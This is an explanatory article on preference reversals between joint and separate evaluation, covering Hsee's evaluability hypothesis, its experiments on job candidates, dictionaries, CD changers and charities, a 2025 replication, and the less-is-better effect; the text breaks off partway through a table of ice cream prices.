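# Preference reversals between joint and separate evaluation

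## Judging options side by side and judging them alone

People who see two options together often value one more, while people who judge each option by itself value the other more. Psychologists call this a preference reversal between *joint evaluation*, in which people judge two or more options while they are in view together, and *separate evaluation*, in which people judge one option with no alternative in view. Researchers have found such reversals since the early 1990s in judgments of salaries, job candidates, household goods, public causes and medical treatments.

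The original demonstration concerned a quarrel between neighbours. Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992), in *Reversals of Preference in Allocation Decisions*, had participants read about a dispute over a vacant lot between two houses, in which the owners had to divide either the revenue from selling the lot or the tax due on it. Each participant took the part of one homeowner and judged possible settlements. Two of them were:

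- Option J: $600 for oneself and $800 for the neighbour
- Option S: $500 for oneself and $500 for the neighbour

When participants saw both settlements together and said which was more acceptable, 75% picked J, but when they saw the settlements one at a time and rated how acceptable each was, 71% rated S higher. These percentages appear in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999), a review that the three experimenters later wrote with the psychologist Christopher Hsee. The review also introduced the letters J, for the option that people favour in joint evaluation, and S, for the one they favour in separate evaluation.

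Option J gives the homeowner $100 more than S, but the neighbour gets $200 more than the homeowner. Bazerman and colleagues suggest that people who judge a single outcome care a great deal about how their payoff compares with the other person's, while people who choose between outcomes care more about their own payoff. The result is awkward for theories of rational choice because the settlements are the same in both cases. Those theories assume what Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, calls procedure invariance: a person's ranking of options should not depend on how they are asked. Hsee and his co-authors explain the shift by the difficulty of judging some attributes without a comparison, such as whether $600 is a good settlement.

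### A continuum with few pure cases

Most people shopping for a car compare several candidates, which is close to pure joint evaluation. Hsee and colleagues note that academics like themselves tend to take up research projects one at a time, which is closer to separate evaluation. A house hunter may do both. She first tours everything on the market without buying, then says yes or no to each new house as it comes up. In the second phase she judges one house at a time, but she remembers the others. Hsee and colleagues therefore treat joint and separate evaluation as the ends of a continuum, though most of the experiments they review sit at one end or the other.

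Researchers use the phrase "separate evaluation" for two different laboratory arrangements. In the first, which Hsee and his co-authors call the pure condition, each person sees a single option and never learns of the other. In the second, the same person judges both options at different times, and may recall the earlier one while judging the later. The neighbour study appears to be of the second kind, since showing that a participant rated S above J requires both ratings from that participant. So 71% favoured S even though some of them could have remembered J.

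In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, Lemli and Landy (2025) use the term sequential evaluation for an arrangement between joint and separate evaluation, in which people see options one at a time until they have judged them all. They asked participants how ethical it would be to fund various cancer treatments, some of which saved more patients while others spared patients more suffering. Participants put more weight on survival when they saw the treatments in pairs than when they saw them in sequence. Lemli and Landy regard this as a conservative test, because participants can compare each treatment in a sequence with those they saw earlier. If participants do make these comparisons from memory, experiments with sequential evaluation should understate the difference between joint and separate evaluation.

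### The mode of judging and the kind of answer

The neighbour study changed two things at once. Participants who saw both settlements together chose between them, while those who saw them separately rated them. A sceptic could therefore attribute the whole reversal to the difference between choosing and rating.

Researchers distinguish *evaluation mode*, which is whether people judge options jointly or separately, from *evaluation scale*, which is the kind of answer they give, such as a choice, a rating or a price. Goldstein and Einhorn drew the same distinction in different terms in 1987. If the reversal comes from the mode, it should still appear when everyone answers on the same scale.

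Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, ran that test. He asked 112 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago to imagine that they owned a consulting firm and needed a programmer who could write in a language called KY. They planned to pay between $20,000 and $40,000 a year. Both candidates had the same degree from the students' own university:

- Candidate J had written 70 KY programs in the last two years and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5.
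- Candidate S had written 10 KY programs in the last two years and had a grade average of 4.9.

Some students saw both candidates, and others saw only one. Every student answered the same question, how much salary they would be willing to pay. Students who saw both offered J $33,200 and S $31,200 on average. Among those who saw one candidate, the average offer was $26,800 for J and $32,700 for S. Since nobody changed scale, the change of mode must have produced the reversal. (Most of the movement is in J, whose average offer fell by $6,400 when S was out of sight.)

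### Choosing, pricing and matching

An economist or psychologist of the 1990s who heard the phrase "preference reversal" would have thought first of gambles. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired bets with nearly equal expected value, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 (and a 1% chance of losing $1) and a 33% chance of winning $16 (and a 67% chance of losing $2). In their largest experiment, 173 students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning a ticket to each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. In every pair where they had chosen the bet they were more likely to win, 127 of the students later put a higher price on the other bet.

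This resembles the neighbour result more closely than one might want. The students chose between bets in pairs but priced them singly, so the mode changed along with the scale. Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed the reversal to the scale. They argued that a person who has to name a price starts from the amount to be won and adjusts it downward, usually by too little, whereas choosing offers no such starting point.

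Later evidence mostly supports them. If people overprice the long shot because both the price and the prize are in dollars, then prizes that are not money should weaken the effect. Slovic recounts in his review that when he and two colleagues tested this, reversals fell from 41% with cash prizes to 24% with prizes such as a week's pass to the cinema. *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals* (López-Pérez and Spiegelman, 2024) reports a more direct check. If people reverse because they lose sight of the other bet while pricing, then reminding them of it should reduce reversals. One group drew each bet and wrote down each decision as they went, so the other bet was usually on paper in front of them. That group reversed more often than the baseline group, and a distracting task between the judgments made no significant difference. Having a drawing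 of the other bet is not quite the same as pricing two bets laid out together, so the experiment does not rule out every influence of evaluation mode. But it makes it hard to believe that the gambling reversal is mainly a case of the joint-separate one.

In the other familiar reversal, people see both options together in both conditions, and only the evaluation scale changes. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), as described by Hsee and colleagues, gave people two candidates for a job as a production engineer. One had a technical score of 86 and a human-relations score of 76; the other had 78 and 91. When asked to choose, most people took the technically stronger candidate. Other participants saw the same candidates with one of the four scores missing, and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. If someone wrote 90 for the first candidate's technical score, for example,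 the actual score of 86 would be too low to make the candidates equal, which implies a preference for the second. Most answers implied that preference.

Nowlis and Simonson's 1997 experiments, which the same review covers, showed that a change of response scale alone can reverse a ranking. They gave everyone several products at once, including microwave ovens. People who chose one leaned towards the cheaper oven, a $139 Goldstar, while people who rated their intention to buy leaned towards the $179 Panasonic. The hiring study shows that a change of evaluation mode can also be enough to reverse a ranking.

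Outside the laboratory, the mode of evaluation and the type of response tend to change together. Choosing between options always involves joint evaluation, because people have to consider both, while people who price something they own usually consider only that item. Lemli and Landy criticize research on choosing and rating for the same problem, since experimenters have typically had people choose between options in pairs but rate them one by one. Many everyday reversals probably have both causes, and measuring how much each contributes requires an experiment that uses the same response scale for joint and separate evaluation.

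### Circular choices, third options and effects that vanish

A person has a circular preference if she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This takes three options, and she can compare each pair side by side. A joint-separate reversal needs only two options, whose order changes when people judge them alone instead of side by side.

Preference reversals and circular preferences are related, as the gambling experiments show. Suppose someone picks the likely bet over the long shot, then prices the long shot higher. If each price is exactly what the bet is worth to her, her preferences are circular: she prefers the likely bet to the long shot, values the long shot the same as its price, prefers that price to the lower price she gave the likely bet, and values that lower price the same as the likely bet. If the prices misstate what the bets are worth to her, her preferences aren't circular, and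 the method of asking has distorted her answer. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman devised a way to tell these cases apart in 1990, and by Slovic's account only 10% of the reversals they observed were truly circular. In the other 90%, the answer depended on the method. These percentages come from gambles and prices and shouldn't be applied to the neighbour and programmer examples, but they do show that a reversal need not imply circular preferences.

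Adding an option to a set can also change how people rank the options already there. For example, a third settlement for the neighbours might offer $550 for oneself and $900 for the neighbour. This settlement is worse than J for anyone who cares about money or equal treatment, and its presence might make J look better and win over some people who would otherwise have chosen S. Lemli and Landy list such "accompanying options" as a source of reversals separate from evaluation mode. People compare options side by side both before and after the addition, so only the set of options changes.

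Some preferences appear in joint evaluation but not in separate evaluation. Hsee cites Fox and Tversky's 1995 work on ambiguity aversion, the dislike of bets with unknown odds, as an example. This effect can show up when the same people judge both options and disappear when different people judge each. Hsee distinguishes it from his own result, in which the preference reverses. Evaluation mode can also change how attractive options look without changing their order. Hsee and Leclerc reported in 1998 that low-quality products looked better in joint evaluation than alone and high-quality products looked worse, but their order stayed the same.

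### Separate groups and how to compare them

Pure separate evaluation requires what psychologists call a between-subjects design, with different people in each condition, because a participant who has already judged J will judge S partly by comparison. Hsee therefore randomly assigned participants to three groups: one judged both options, one judged only J, and one judged only S. In a companion study of second-hand music dictionaries, he told the people in the separate groups that the shop had only one dictionary. All three groups had the same budget in mind, which presumably helped them use the money scale similarly. Because no participant ranks the options in separate evaluation, the reversal exists only between groups, and whether it shows that any one person is inconsistent is a further question.

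It also calls for an unusual test. In the joint group each person values both options, so the difference between J and S is a difference within persons. In the separate groups it is a difference between strangers. Hsee's statistic takes the J-minus-S difference in joint evaluation, subtracts the J-minus-S difference in separate evaluation, and divides the result by its standard error, a measure of how far it would wobble from sample to sample by chance. In symbols:

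t = [(J₁ − S₁) − (J₂ − S₂)] / √(v₁/n₁ + vⱼ/nⱼ + vₛ/nₛ)

Here J₁ and S₁ are the average values the joint group gives the two options, and J₂ and S₂ are the averages from the two separate groups. The v and n terms are the variances and numbers of participants for the joint group, the J-only group and the S-only group, in that order. For the formula to work, the joint group's single variance must be the variance of the differences between the two values each member gives.

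For the programmers, the numerator is (33,200 − 31,200) − (26,800 − 32,700) = 2,000 + 5,900 = $7,900. Hsee reports a t of 4.94, which implies a standard error of about $1,600. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a thousand.

A reversal requires the difference between the options to have opposite signs in joint and separate evaluation. A large t is not enough to show this, because it measures only how much the difference changes between the two modes. It would be just as large if people preferred J both times, by a wide margin in joint evaluation and a narrow one in separate. In the hiring study, the evidence for a difference is very strong in separate evaluation (t = 5.50) but rather weak in joint evaluation (t = 1.65, which chance would produce about one time in ten). In the dictionary study, it is strong in joint evaluation (t = 7.11) and weak in separate evaluation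 (t = 1.69). Hsee's data leave little doubt that evaluation mode changed the valuations in both studies, but in each study one of the two differences needed for a reversal could be due to chance.

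## The evaluability hypothesis

In the hiring study, students offered the candidate with 70 KY programs far less when they saw that candidate alone than when they saw both candidates. Their offers to the candidate with the 4.9 grade average changed much less. Hsee attributes this difference to what the students knew. They attended the university that had awarded the grades, so they could tell that 4.9 out of 5 is excellent and 3.0 is not. Most had little idea how many KY programs a new graduate should have written, so they could judge 70 only by comparing it with the other candidate's 10.

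Hsee calls an attribute hard to evaluate independently when a person cannot tell how good a given value of it is without a comparison, and easy to evaluate when the person can. The evaluability hypothesis applies to two options, one better on a hard attribute and the other better on an easy one. In 1996 he proposed that the hard attribute has less impact in separate evaluation than in joint evaluation, and the easy attribute has more. In a 1999 review, Hsee and colleagues made the slightly weaker claim that comparison helps people more with the hard attribute than with the easy one, so the hard attribute gains influence relative to the easy one in joint evaluation.

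Both versions predict that in any reversal, J will be better on the hard attribute and S on the easy one. A reversal in the opposite direction would count against the hypothesis, but the absence of a reversal would not, because the hard attribute may lose too little influence to change the order, and because people who already prefer S when they see both options have no ranking to reverse. Hsee therefore advises a job applicant who beats her rival on a hard attribute to try to be interviewed alongside the rival, and one who is stronger on an easy attribute to ask for a different day.

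A value can be precise and familiar and still be hard to evaluate. A traveller who hears that a hotel room abroad costs $50 a night understands the price, but she can't tell whether it's a bargain unless she knows the local prices. The difficulty also depends on who is judging. A business school admissions officer can easily judge a score on the GMAT, the entrance test for such schools, but most other people can't. Yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a vase is broken, are usually easy for everyone to evaluate because people know what the alternative is. Lemli and Landy observe that the easy attribute in this line of research is often qualitative, while the hard one is almost always a quantity.

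### What a value looks like on its own

Hsee and colleagues describe the effect of knowledge with a graph that they call an evaluation function. It plots how good a value seems on its own against the value itself. They assume that people care about the attribute and know whether more of it is better or worse. Take two business school applicants who differ only in their GMAT scores, 610 and 590. Anyone who sees both will prefer the 610. If different people judge each applicant, the result depends on what they know about the test:

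- People who know only that higher is better cannot place either score, so on average they rate both as neutral. The function is a flat line.
- People who also know a neutral point, such as the average score, can sort scores into good and bad. The function is a step. If the average is 500, both applicants look good and get similar ratings. If it is 600, one looks good and the other bad.
- People who know the worst and best possible scores can place any score between them. The function is a slope, and a narrower range makes it steeper. A gap of 20 points matters more if scores run from 550 to 650 than if they run from 400 to 800.

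Real people fall between these cases. Someone who knows nothing about the GMAT will still suspect that a score of 0 is bad, and someone who knows only that the average is 600 will guess that 601 is not much better and that 700 is. So in practice the flat line should tilt a little, and the step should look more like an S.

The review includes a test of these shapes on 294 college students. Each student read about Jane, a foreign applicant who had taken an "Academic Potential Exam" in her own country, and rated her potential to succeed in college from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good). The questionnaire had twelve versions, which combined four exam scores with three states of knowledge, and each student received one. The average ratings were:

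| What the students knew | Jane scored 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the distribution | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst score is 1,100 and the best is 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

From the lowest score to the highest, ratings rose by 0.71 points among students who knew nothing about the distribution, by 2.28 among those who knew the average, and by 5.26 among those who knew the range. The same 300-point difference in exam scores therefore raised ratings about seven times as much among students who knew the range as among those who knew nothing. Among students who knew the average, most of the rise came between 1,200 and 1,300, on either side of the average, and ratings did not differ reliably between 1,100 and 1,200 or between 1,300 and 1,400. Students who knew the range gave reliably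 different ratings to all four scores.

The evidence for the flat line is weaker than for the other shapes. With about 25 students per version, the experiment could easily have missed a gentle slope, and the ratings do rise slightly, which Hsee and colleagues attribute to students' knowledge of other tests. Each student also judged only one applicant, so the experiment shows how much an attribute counts in separate evaluation but does not show whether the difference is enough to reverse a ranking.

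### How far the hard attribute has to fade

Neither paper puts the hypothesis into an inequality, but a simple one (an illustration, in notation that isn't theirs) shows what a reversal requires. Suppose that J is better on the hard attribute x and S is better on the easy attribute y. Call the gaps between the two options Δx and Δy, and call the weights that people give the attributes w_x and w_y. Let s_x and s_y, each between 0 and 1, stand for how far a gap registers when each person sees only one option, where 1 means as fully as in a side-by-side comparison. In joint evaluation, J wins if

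w_xΔx > w_yΔy

In separate evaluation, S wins if

s_x · w_xΔx < s_y · w_yΔy

The ranking reverses when both are true, which is to say when

s_x / s_y < (w_yΔy) / (w_xΔx) < 1

Suppose J leads by a weighted 10 on the hard attribute and S leads by a weighted 6 on the easy one. People who see both options prefer J by 4. Suppose also that when people see one option alone, the hard attribute has 0.3 of its full effect and the easy one has 0.9. J's advantage then shrinks to 3 and S's to 5.4, so S wins by 2.4. The inequality holds because 0.3/0.9, about 0.33, is below 6/10.

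A reversal requires the two attributes to differ in evaluability. If both register at 0.3, J still wins in separate evaluation, by 3 to 1.8, and if both register at 0.9, it wins by 9 to 5.4. The reversal can disappear before the hard attribute becomes as easy to evaluate as the other one. If s_x rises from 0.3 to 0.6, J wins by 6 to 5.4. J also wins in separate evaluation if its lead in joint evaluation is large enough. With weighted gaps of 10 and 2, for example, it wins by 3 to 1.8.

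The illustration simplifies by treating s_x as a fixed number, but the evaluation functions imply that it depends on the particular values. People judge GMAT scores of 590 and 610 very differently if the average is 600, but almost the same if the average is 500. The illustration also keeps the weights the same in both modes, which conflicts with some rival accounts, including the proposal that people think more about what they should want when they compare options.

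### From explaining reversals to switching them off

It is easy to identify a hard-to-evaluate attribute once the result is known. In the neighbours' quarrel, Hsee and colleagues take the homeowner's own payoff to be hard to judge and the equality of the split to be easy. They interpret a 1993 voting study by Lowenthal in the same way. Her participants voted for a congressional candidate who would create 5,000 jobs but had a misdemeanour conviction over one who would create 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. When they rated the candidates separately, they preferred the one with the clean record. Voters can easily see that a conviction is bad, but few know whether 5,000 jobs is a lot for a member of Congress to create.

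This kind of explanation can be applied too broadly. In a related study with MBA students, the attribute that was supposedly hard to evaluate was salary, which MBA students know well. Hsee and colleagues reply in a footnote that a comparison may have made the salaries even easier to evaluate. But a comparison nearly always adds some information, so by that argument almost any number could count as the hard attribute. A convincing test has to establish which attribute is hard to evaluate independently of the reversal or, better still, change how hard it is.

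Hsee's 1996 experiments move in this direction. He began with a demonstration, in which 116 students from two Chicago universities imagined that they were music majors with between $10 and $50 to spend on a second-hand music dictionary:

- Dictionary J had 20,000 entries and a torn cover, and was otherwise like new.
- Dictionary S had 10,000 entries and was like new.

Students who saw both were willing to pay more for J, and students who saw only one were willing to pay more for S. Hsee points out that the easy-to-evaluate attribute here was yes-or-no and the hard one was a quantity, as in the earlier studies he was explaining. Perhaps people who see a single option simply respond to obvious defects.

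Hsee used the programmers to address that problem, since grades and programs are both quantities. He also measured evaluability directly. After students in the separate groups had made their offers, they rated how clear an idea they had of what each of the candidate's values meant, from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea). The average was 3.7 for the grades and 2.1 for the programs. From these ratings, the hypothesis correctly predicted which candidate would gain from a comparison. But grades and programming experience also differ in other ways. For example, an employer may consider experience more important, and focus more on what is important when she has to compare candidates. To rule out such explanations, Hsee kept the products the same and changed what the students knew about them.

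In the television study, 98 students at the University of Chicago were shopping for a basic colour set, of a kind that usually cost around $200. The salespeople in the imaginary shop knew nothing about televisions, so the students had only two ratings on the tag to go by:

- Television J had a clarity rating of 90 and a warranty rating of 9.
- Television S had a clarity rating of 40 and a warranty rating of 18.

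At first the students knew only that higher was better on both ratings, so both attributes were hard to evaluate. There was no reversal. Students offered more for J in joint evaluation and somewhat more for it in separate evaluation, though the difference in separate evaluation was not reliable. Hsee then told them that the warranty rating was the length of the warranty in months, and they priced the sets again. Students who saw both sets still offered more for J, but those who saw only one now offered more for S.

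Every student went through the two stages in the same order, so the new information may simply have drawn attention to the warranty. But if that were the whole explanation, the added attention should also have hurt J in joint evaluation, and J kept a clear lead there.

The CD changers make the strongest case, because there Hsee removed a reversal by adding information, and he used different students for each level of information. The 202 participants, from the University of Illinois at Chicago, priced one or both of two machines of the same brand:

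- CD changer J had a total harmonic distortion of 0.003% and held 5 CDs.
- CD changer S had a total harmonic distortion of 0.01% and held 20 CDs.

Hsee told all of them that the distortion figure measured sound quality and that lower was better. He told some of them, in addition, that most CD changers on the market ranged from 0.002% (best) to 0.012% (worst). The average prices that students were willing to pay were:

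| | CD changer J | CD changer S |
|---|---|---|
| Range not stated, joint evaluation | $228 | $204 |
| Range not stated, separate evaluation | $212 | $256 |
| Range stated, joint evaluation | $222 | $186 |
| Range stated, separate evaluation | $222 | $177 |

Preferences reversed between joint and separate evaluation when students didn't know the range, but students who knew it priced J higher in both. Knowing the range lowered S's price in separate evaluation by $79 and raised J's by only $10. Presumably 0.01% sounds tiny to someone who has nothing to compare it with, but the range shows that it is close to the worst on the market. Students who judged one machine and knew the range gave prices very similar to those of students who saw both.

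The students' ratings confirm that the information worked as intended. On the four-point scale, their rating of how well they understood the distortion figure rose from 1.98 to 2.53, while their rating for CD capacity barely changed, from 3.25 to 3.22. Distortion was still harder to judge than capacity when the reversal disappeared, as one would expect from the inequality, since people need only judge the hard attribute well enough for J's advantage to outweigh S's.

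### One weak half in every experiment

In all four studies the change between modes is statistically secure. The two leads that make up a reversal are less so, as the t statistics that Hsee reports show:

| Study | J ahead in joint evaluation | S ahead in separate evaluation | Change between modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries | 7.11 (p < .001) | 1.69 (p = .10) | 4.56 (p < .001) |
| Programmers | 1.65 (p = .10) | 5.50 (p < .001) | 4.94 (p < .001) |
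| Televisions, warranty explained | 4.33 (p < .001) | 1.56 (p = .12) | 3.47 (p < .01) |
| CD changers, range not stated | 1.96 (p = .06) | 2.70 (p < .01) | 3.32 (p < .01) |

In every study, one of the two evaluation modes showed a difference between the options that was not significant at the 5% level. That mode was joint evaluation for the programmers and CD changers, and separate evaluation for the dictionaries and televisions.

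The inequality may explain why this keeps happening. Changing the evaluation mode shifts the difference between the options by a certain amount, and J's lead in joint evaluation and S's lead in separate evaluation must add up to that amount. In the worked example, J led by 4 in joint evaluation and S by 2.4 in separate evaluation. If the weighted gap on the easy attribute were 8 instead of 6, J's joint lead would shrink to 2 and S's separate lead would grow to 4.2. Unless the two attributes differ more in evaluability, an experimenter can increase one lead only by reducing the other. A sample large enough to detect the shift may well be too small to confirm both halves of the reversal.

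All four of the weak differences point in the predicted direction, which would happen one time in sixteen if each were a coin toss. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a researcher whose averages had pointed the other way would have had no reversal to publish.

Other experiments have confirmed both halves. In an experiment from *The Closing-the-Gap Effect*, 273 people rated how likely they were to buy candy from students who were raising money towards a goal. In joint evaluation they favoured the student who was farther from the goal (5.90 against 4.73), and in separate evaluation the student who was closer to it (5.78 against 5.33). Both differences were statistically significant at the 5% level, though the one in separate evaluation only narrowly (p = .04).

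### The programmers again, with 896 people

Wong and Feldman (2025), in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, repeated the hiring study as part of a Registered Report, a format in which a journal accepts a study's plan before the data are collected. They recruited 896 Americans online, eight times as many as Hsee had. About a third saw only candidate J, a third only candidate S, and a third both. To allow for three decades of inflation, they had participants choose offers on a scale from "$50,000 or less" to "$150,000 or more", in steps of $10,000. Each person also took part in six other decision experiments, in random order.

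The result reappeared in separate evaluation, where candidate S averaged 4.94 on the scale and candidate J averaged 3.89, a gap of roughly $10,500. Hedges' g was 0.47, meaning the gap was nearly half a standard deviation. In joint evaluation, J came close to S but did not overtake it. S averaged 4.90 and J averaged 4.80, a difference indistinguishable from zero (g = 0.05).

Wong and Feldman tested the difference between the two candidates in joint evaluation as though different people had judged each one, although the same people judged both. That kind of test can miss a small but consistent difference. This hardly matters here, because the observed difference favoured S, and a reversal would require it to favour the other candidate.

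The replication supports much of the original finding. As in 1996, most of the change was in candidate J, whose average offer rose by 0.91 steps when people could see both candidates, while candidate S's moved by 0.04. Hsee's test for a change between modes gives a t of about 3.7 on the published averages and standard deviations, even on the cautious assumption that a person's offers to the two candidates were unrelated. So evaluation mode changed how much programming experience counted, in the predicted direction. The replication doesn't support the claim that people who see both candidates would pay the more experienced one more, which was already the weaker half of the finding in 1996.

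In the terms of the illustration, the two weighted gaps were about equal for the Americans in 2024, so (w_yΔy)/(w_xΔx) was close to 1. J therefore had no lead in joint evaluation, although separate evaluation could still produce a lead for S. Wong and Feldman think the most likely explanation is that people now see such candidates differently than students did in the 1990s, but they have no direct evidence for this.

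They also mention that some participants may have misread the grades. They kept Hsee's five-point scale and stated it in the question, but American universities mostly use a four-point scale, on which 4.9 is impossible and 3.0 is respectable. Such confusion would make the easy attribute harder to judge, which could help explain why the difference in separate evaluation was also much smaller than in 1996, when by their calculation it was 1.28 standard deviations. It's less clear that it would explain why J had no lead in joint evaluation. If anything, confusing grades should count for less there, which would help J.

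### Overhead and lives saved

The hypothesis has also been applied to charitable giving. Donors often judge a charity by its overhead, the share of donations that it spends on administration, though this is a poor measure of how much good the charity does per dollar. Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014), in *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, suspected that donors rely on overhead because it's easy to judge. A percentage has a fixed minimum and maximum, whereas the number of lives saved per $1,000 has no obvious scale, and few people know what a good number would be.

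In their first study, 94 Americans said how much they would hypothetically give to one or both of two charities:

- Charity J spent $600 of every $1,000 on administration and saved 5 lives with the rest.
- Charity S spent $50 of every $1,000 on administration and saved 2 lives with the rest.

People who saw only one charity gave an average of $254 to S or $156 to J. People who saw both gave an average of $310 to J and $102 to S. Both differences are statistically reliable. However, people who saw both could give no more than $500 in total, a limit the separate groups did not have. Giving more to one charity left less for the other, which makes the joint group's answers more like a choice and may have exaggerated J's lead.

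In the second study, with 201 participants, the number of lives saved made little difference when people evaluated a charity alone. Two of the charities had 5% overhead, but one saved 5 lives per $1,000 and the other saved 2. People who saw only one of them gave $284 to the charity that saved 5 lives and $316 to the charity that saved 2. That difference is well within chance, so the evaluation function for lives saved was essentially flat. Overhead made a large difference. People gave charities that saved 5 lives $284 at 5% overhead, $192 at 30%, and $117 at 90%.

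In the joint conditions, each of these three charities appeared beside the one that saved 2 lives and received more than it did, but the margin narrowed as overhead rose. With 5% overhead, the average gifts were $358 to the charity that saved more lives and $60 to the other. With 90% overhead, they were $241 and $161, a difference that just missed significance at the 5% level. Even donors who could see that one charity saved more lives gave it less when it spent more on administration. Caviola and colleagues conclude that many people value low overhead for its own sake, though they allow that donors may take high overhead as a sign of waste or corruption. Either way, overhead, the attribute that is easier to evaluate, had some influence of its own, as the hypothesis assumes, and wasn't only a substitute for lives saved.

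The effect was weaker when the charities reduced carbon emissions. J cut 500 tons of CO₂ per $1,000 with 60% overhead, and S cut 200 tons with 5%. The 84 participants reliably favoured S in separate evaluation, $230 to $129. J's lead in joint evaluation, $240 to $181, could easily be chance, though the change between modes was reliable. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may not see much of a difference between 200 and 500 tons. If so, donors comparing the charities can see which number is larger but not how much the difference matters.

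Their last study changed how the hard-to-evaluate attribute was presented. All 143 participants considered the same charity on its own, with 5% overhead. Some read that it saved 2 lives per $1,000, and others that it saved 2 lives out of every 10 at risk. The average gift was $287 in the plain version and $224 in the version with the ratio. Caviola and colleagues take this as evidence that a ratio supplies a reference point, which fits the test-score study, in which students who knew the ends of the scale made much sharper distinctions. But the ratio also tells donors that eight people will die. The study shows that a poor ratio lowers donations. To show that ratios make donors more sensitive to the number of lives saved, it would also have needed a charity that saves 8 out of 10.

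### From reversals to sensitivity

A flat evaluation function matters even when nobody is choosing between two options. In a 1992 survey by Desvousges and colleagues, which Hsee and colleagues discuss, three groups said how much they would pay each year to keep 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively. The hypothesis implies that none of the groups could tell whether their number was large, and that the number would matter more if the same people considered all three. No one tested this with the birds, but Frederick and Fischhoff reported in 1998 that people who judged several goods of different sizes were much more sensitive to size than people who judged one each.

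The broader question is when people respond at all to differences in something they care about. A 2005 article, *When is more better*, answered it in terms of evaluability, separate evaluation, and whether people rely on feeling instead of calculation. *General Evaluability Theory* (Hsee and Zhang, 2010) focuses on when people are sensitive to different levels of a variable such as income, petrol prices or air temperature, and when they wrongly predict how sensitive they or others will be. It treats preference reversals between joint and separate evaluation as a special case, in which people are more sensitive to one attribute than to another when they judge each option alone.

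In this theory, evaluability depends on the mode of evaluation, on how much the person knows about the attribute, and on whether the ability to judge it is inherent or learned. People can tell that a room is too cold without being taught, but they have to learn what counts as a good distortion rating. Lu and Hsee (2018), in *Joint evaluation versus single evaluation*, say the effect of each factor depends on the other two. For example, comparing the CD changers made a large difference to students who did not know the range of distortion ratings, but almost none to students who did.

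The general theory covers far more than the original hypothesis, including why people neglect how long an experience lasted and why they mispredict their future feelings. Because it is so broad, the problem of deciding independently which attributes are evaluable returns. *On the Evaluability of Effort*, which applies the theory to how hard people find tasks of memory, movement and perception, treats the mismatch between single and joint ratings as a sign of how well people can evaluate effort. This is a reasonable way to measure evaluability if the theory is true, but the mismatch cannot also be evidence for the theory, because it is what evaluability is supposed to explain. In the programmer and CD-changer studies, Hsee avoided this circularity by asking the students themselves how well they knew what each value meant.

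## When the worse option wins in isolation

In the examples so far, either ranking could be right. An employer may reasonably care more about experience than about grades, and a music student may reasonably prefer a clean dictionary to a long one. A legitimate taste can't explain a preference for S when S is a dominated option, meaning that it is worse than J in some respect and better in none. For example, eight ounces of ice cream dominates seven ounces of the same ice cream. If people offer more for the seven ounces when they see each serving alone, their offers imply a ranking that they would reject if they saw both.

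In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) ran four experiments in which people valued a cheaper or smaller option more highly in separate evaluation, which he calls the less-is-better effect. Earlier studies had found similar effects. In a 1992 study that he cites, Michael Birnbaum and colleagues found that people could value a chance of winning $96 or nothing more highly than the same chance of winning $96 or $24. Medvec, Madey and Gilovich reported in 1995 that silver medallists were often less happy than bronze medallists. But gambles involve risk, and a silver medallist may be thinking about the gold she nearly won. Hsee looked for the effect in ordinary goods, where neither complication arises.

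### Ice cream, dishes and a scarf

In one experiment, 69 college students imagined that they were on a beach by Lake Michigan in summer, where a vendor was selling Haagen-Dazs by the cup. They saw a drawing of one or both of these servings, with the measurements, and named the most they would pay:

- Serving J: 8 ounces of ice cream in a 10-ounce cup
- Serving S: 7 ounces of ice cream in a 5-ounce cup

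Another 98 students saw actual-size drawings without measurements, since shoppers rarely know how many ounces they are buying. This time serving J exactly filled its cup, and only S rose above the rim.

In the dinnerware experiment, 104 students imagined a clearance sale in a shop where sets normally cost between $30 and $60:

- Set J: 8 dinner plates, 8 bowls and 8 dessert plates, all in good condition, with 8 cups (2 of them broken) and 8 saucers (7 of them broken)
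- Set S: 8 dinner plates, 8 bowls and 8 dessert plates, all in good condition

Set J contains everything in set S, plus six good cups and a good saucer.

Hsee also had 83 students imagine that a friend had given them a goodbye present before a year abroad. Half of the present's description was about the shop:

- Gift J: a $55 wool coat, from a shop whose coats cost between $50 and $500
- Gift S: a $45 wool scarf, from a shop whose scarves cost between $5 and $50

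Each student read about one gift and rated the friend's generosity from 0 to 6. No student saw both gifts, so the letter J marks the coat as the one Hsee expected people to favour in a comparison.

In all of these pairs, the buyer wants an amount of something that is hard to judge on its own. But each amount comes with a reference, such as the size of the cup, and anyone can see whether the amount exceeds the reference or falls short of it.

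| Option | Hard to judge alone | Reference | Easy to judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving J | 8 ounces | 10-ounce cup | Underfilled |
| Serving S | 7 ounces | 5-ounce cup | Overfilled |
| Set J | 31 good pieces | 40 pieces in the set | Some broken |
| Set S | 24 good pieces | 24 pieces in the set | None broken |
| Gift J | $55 | Coats at $50 to $500 | Near the bottom of the range |
| Gift S | $45 | Scarves at $5 to $50 | Near the top of the range |

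In the previous section's illustration, the easy attribute had its own weight, w_y, because grades matter to an employer. In the ice cream case, w_y should be zero, because how full the cup is gives no useful information to a buyer who knows how much ice cream it holds. J should then win in separate evaluation as long as people are at all sensitive to the extra ounce (s_x > 0). It can lose only if they use the cup's fullness as a substitute for the amount.

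The students' average offers suggest that they did:

| | J alone | S alone | J beside S | S beside J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream, with measurements | $1.66 | $2.26 | $1.85 | $1.56 |
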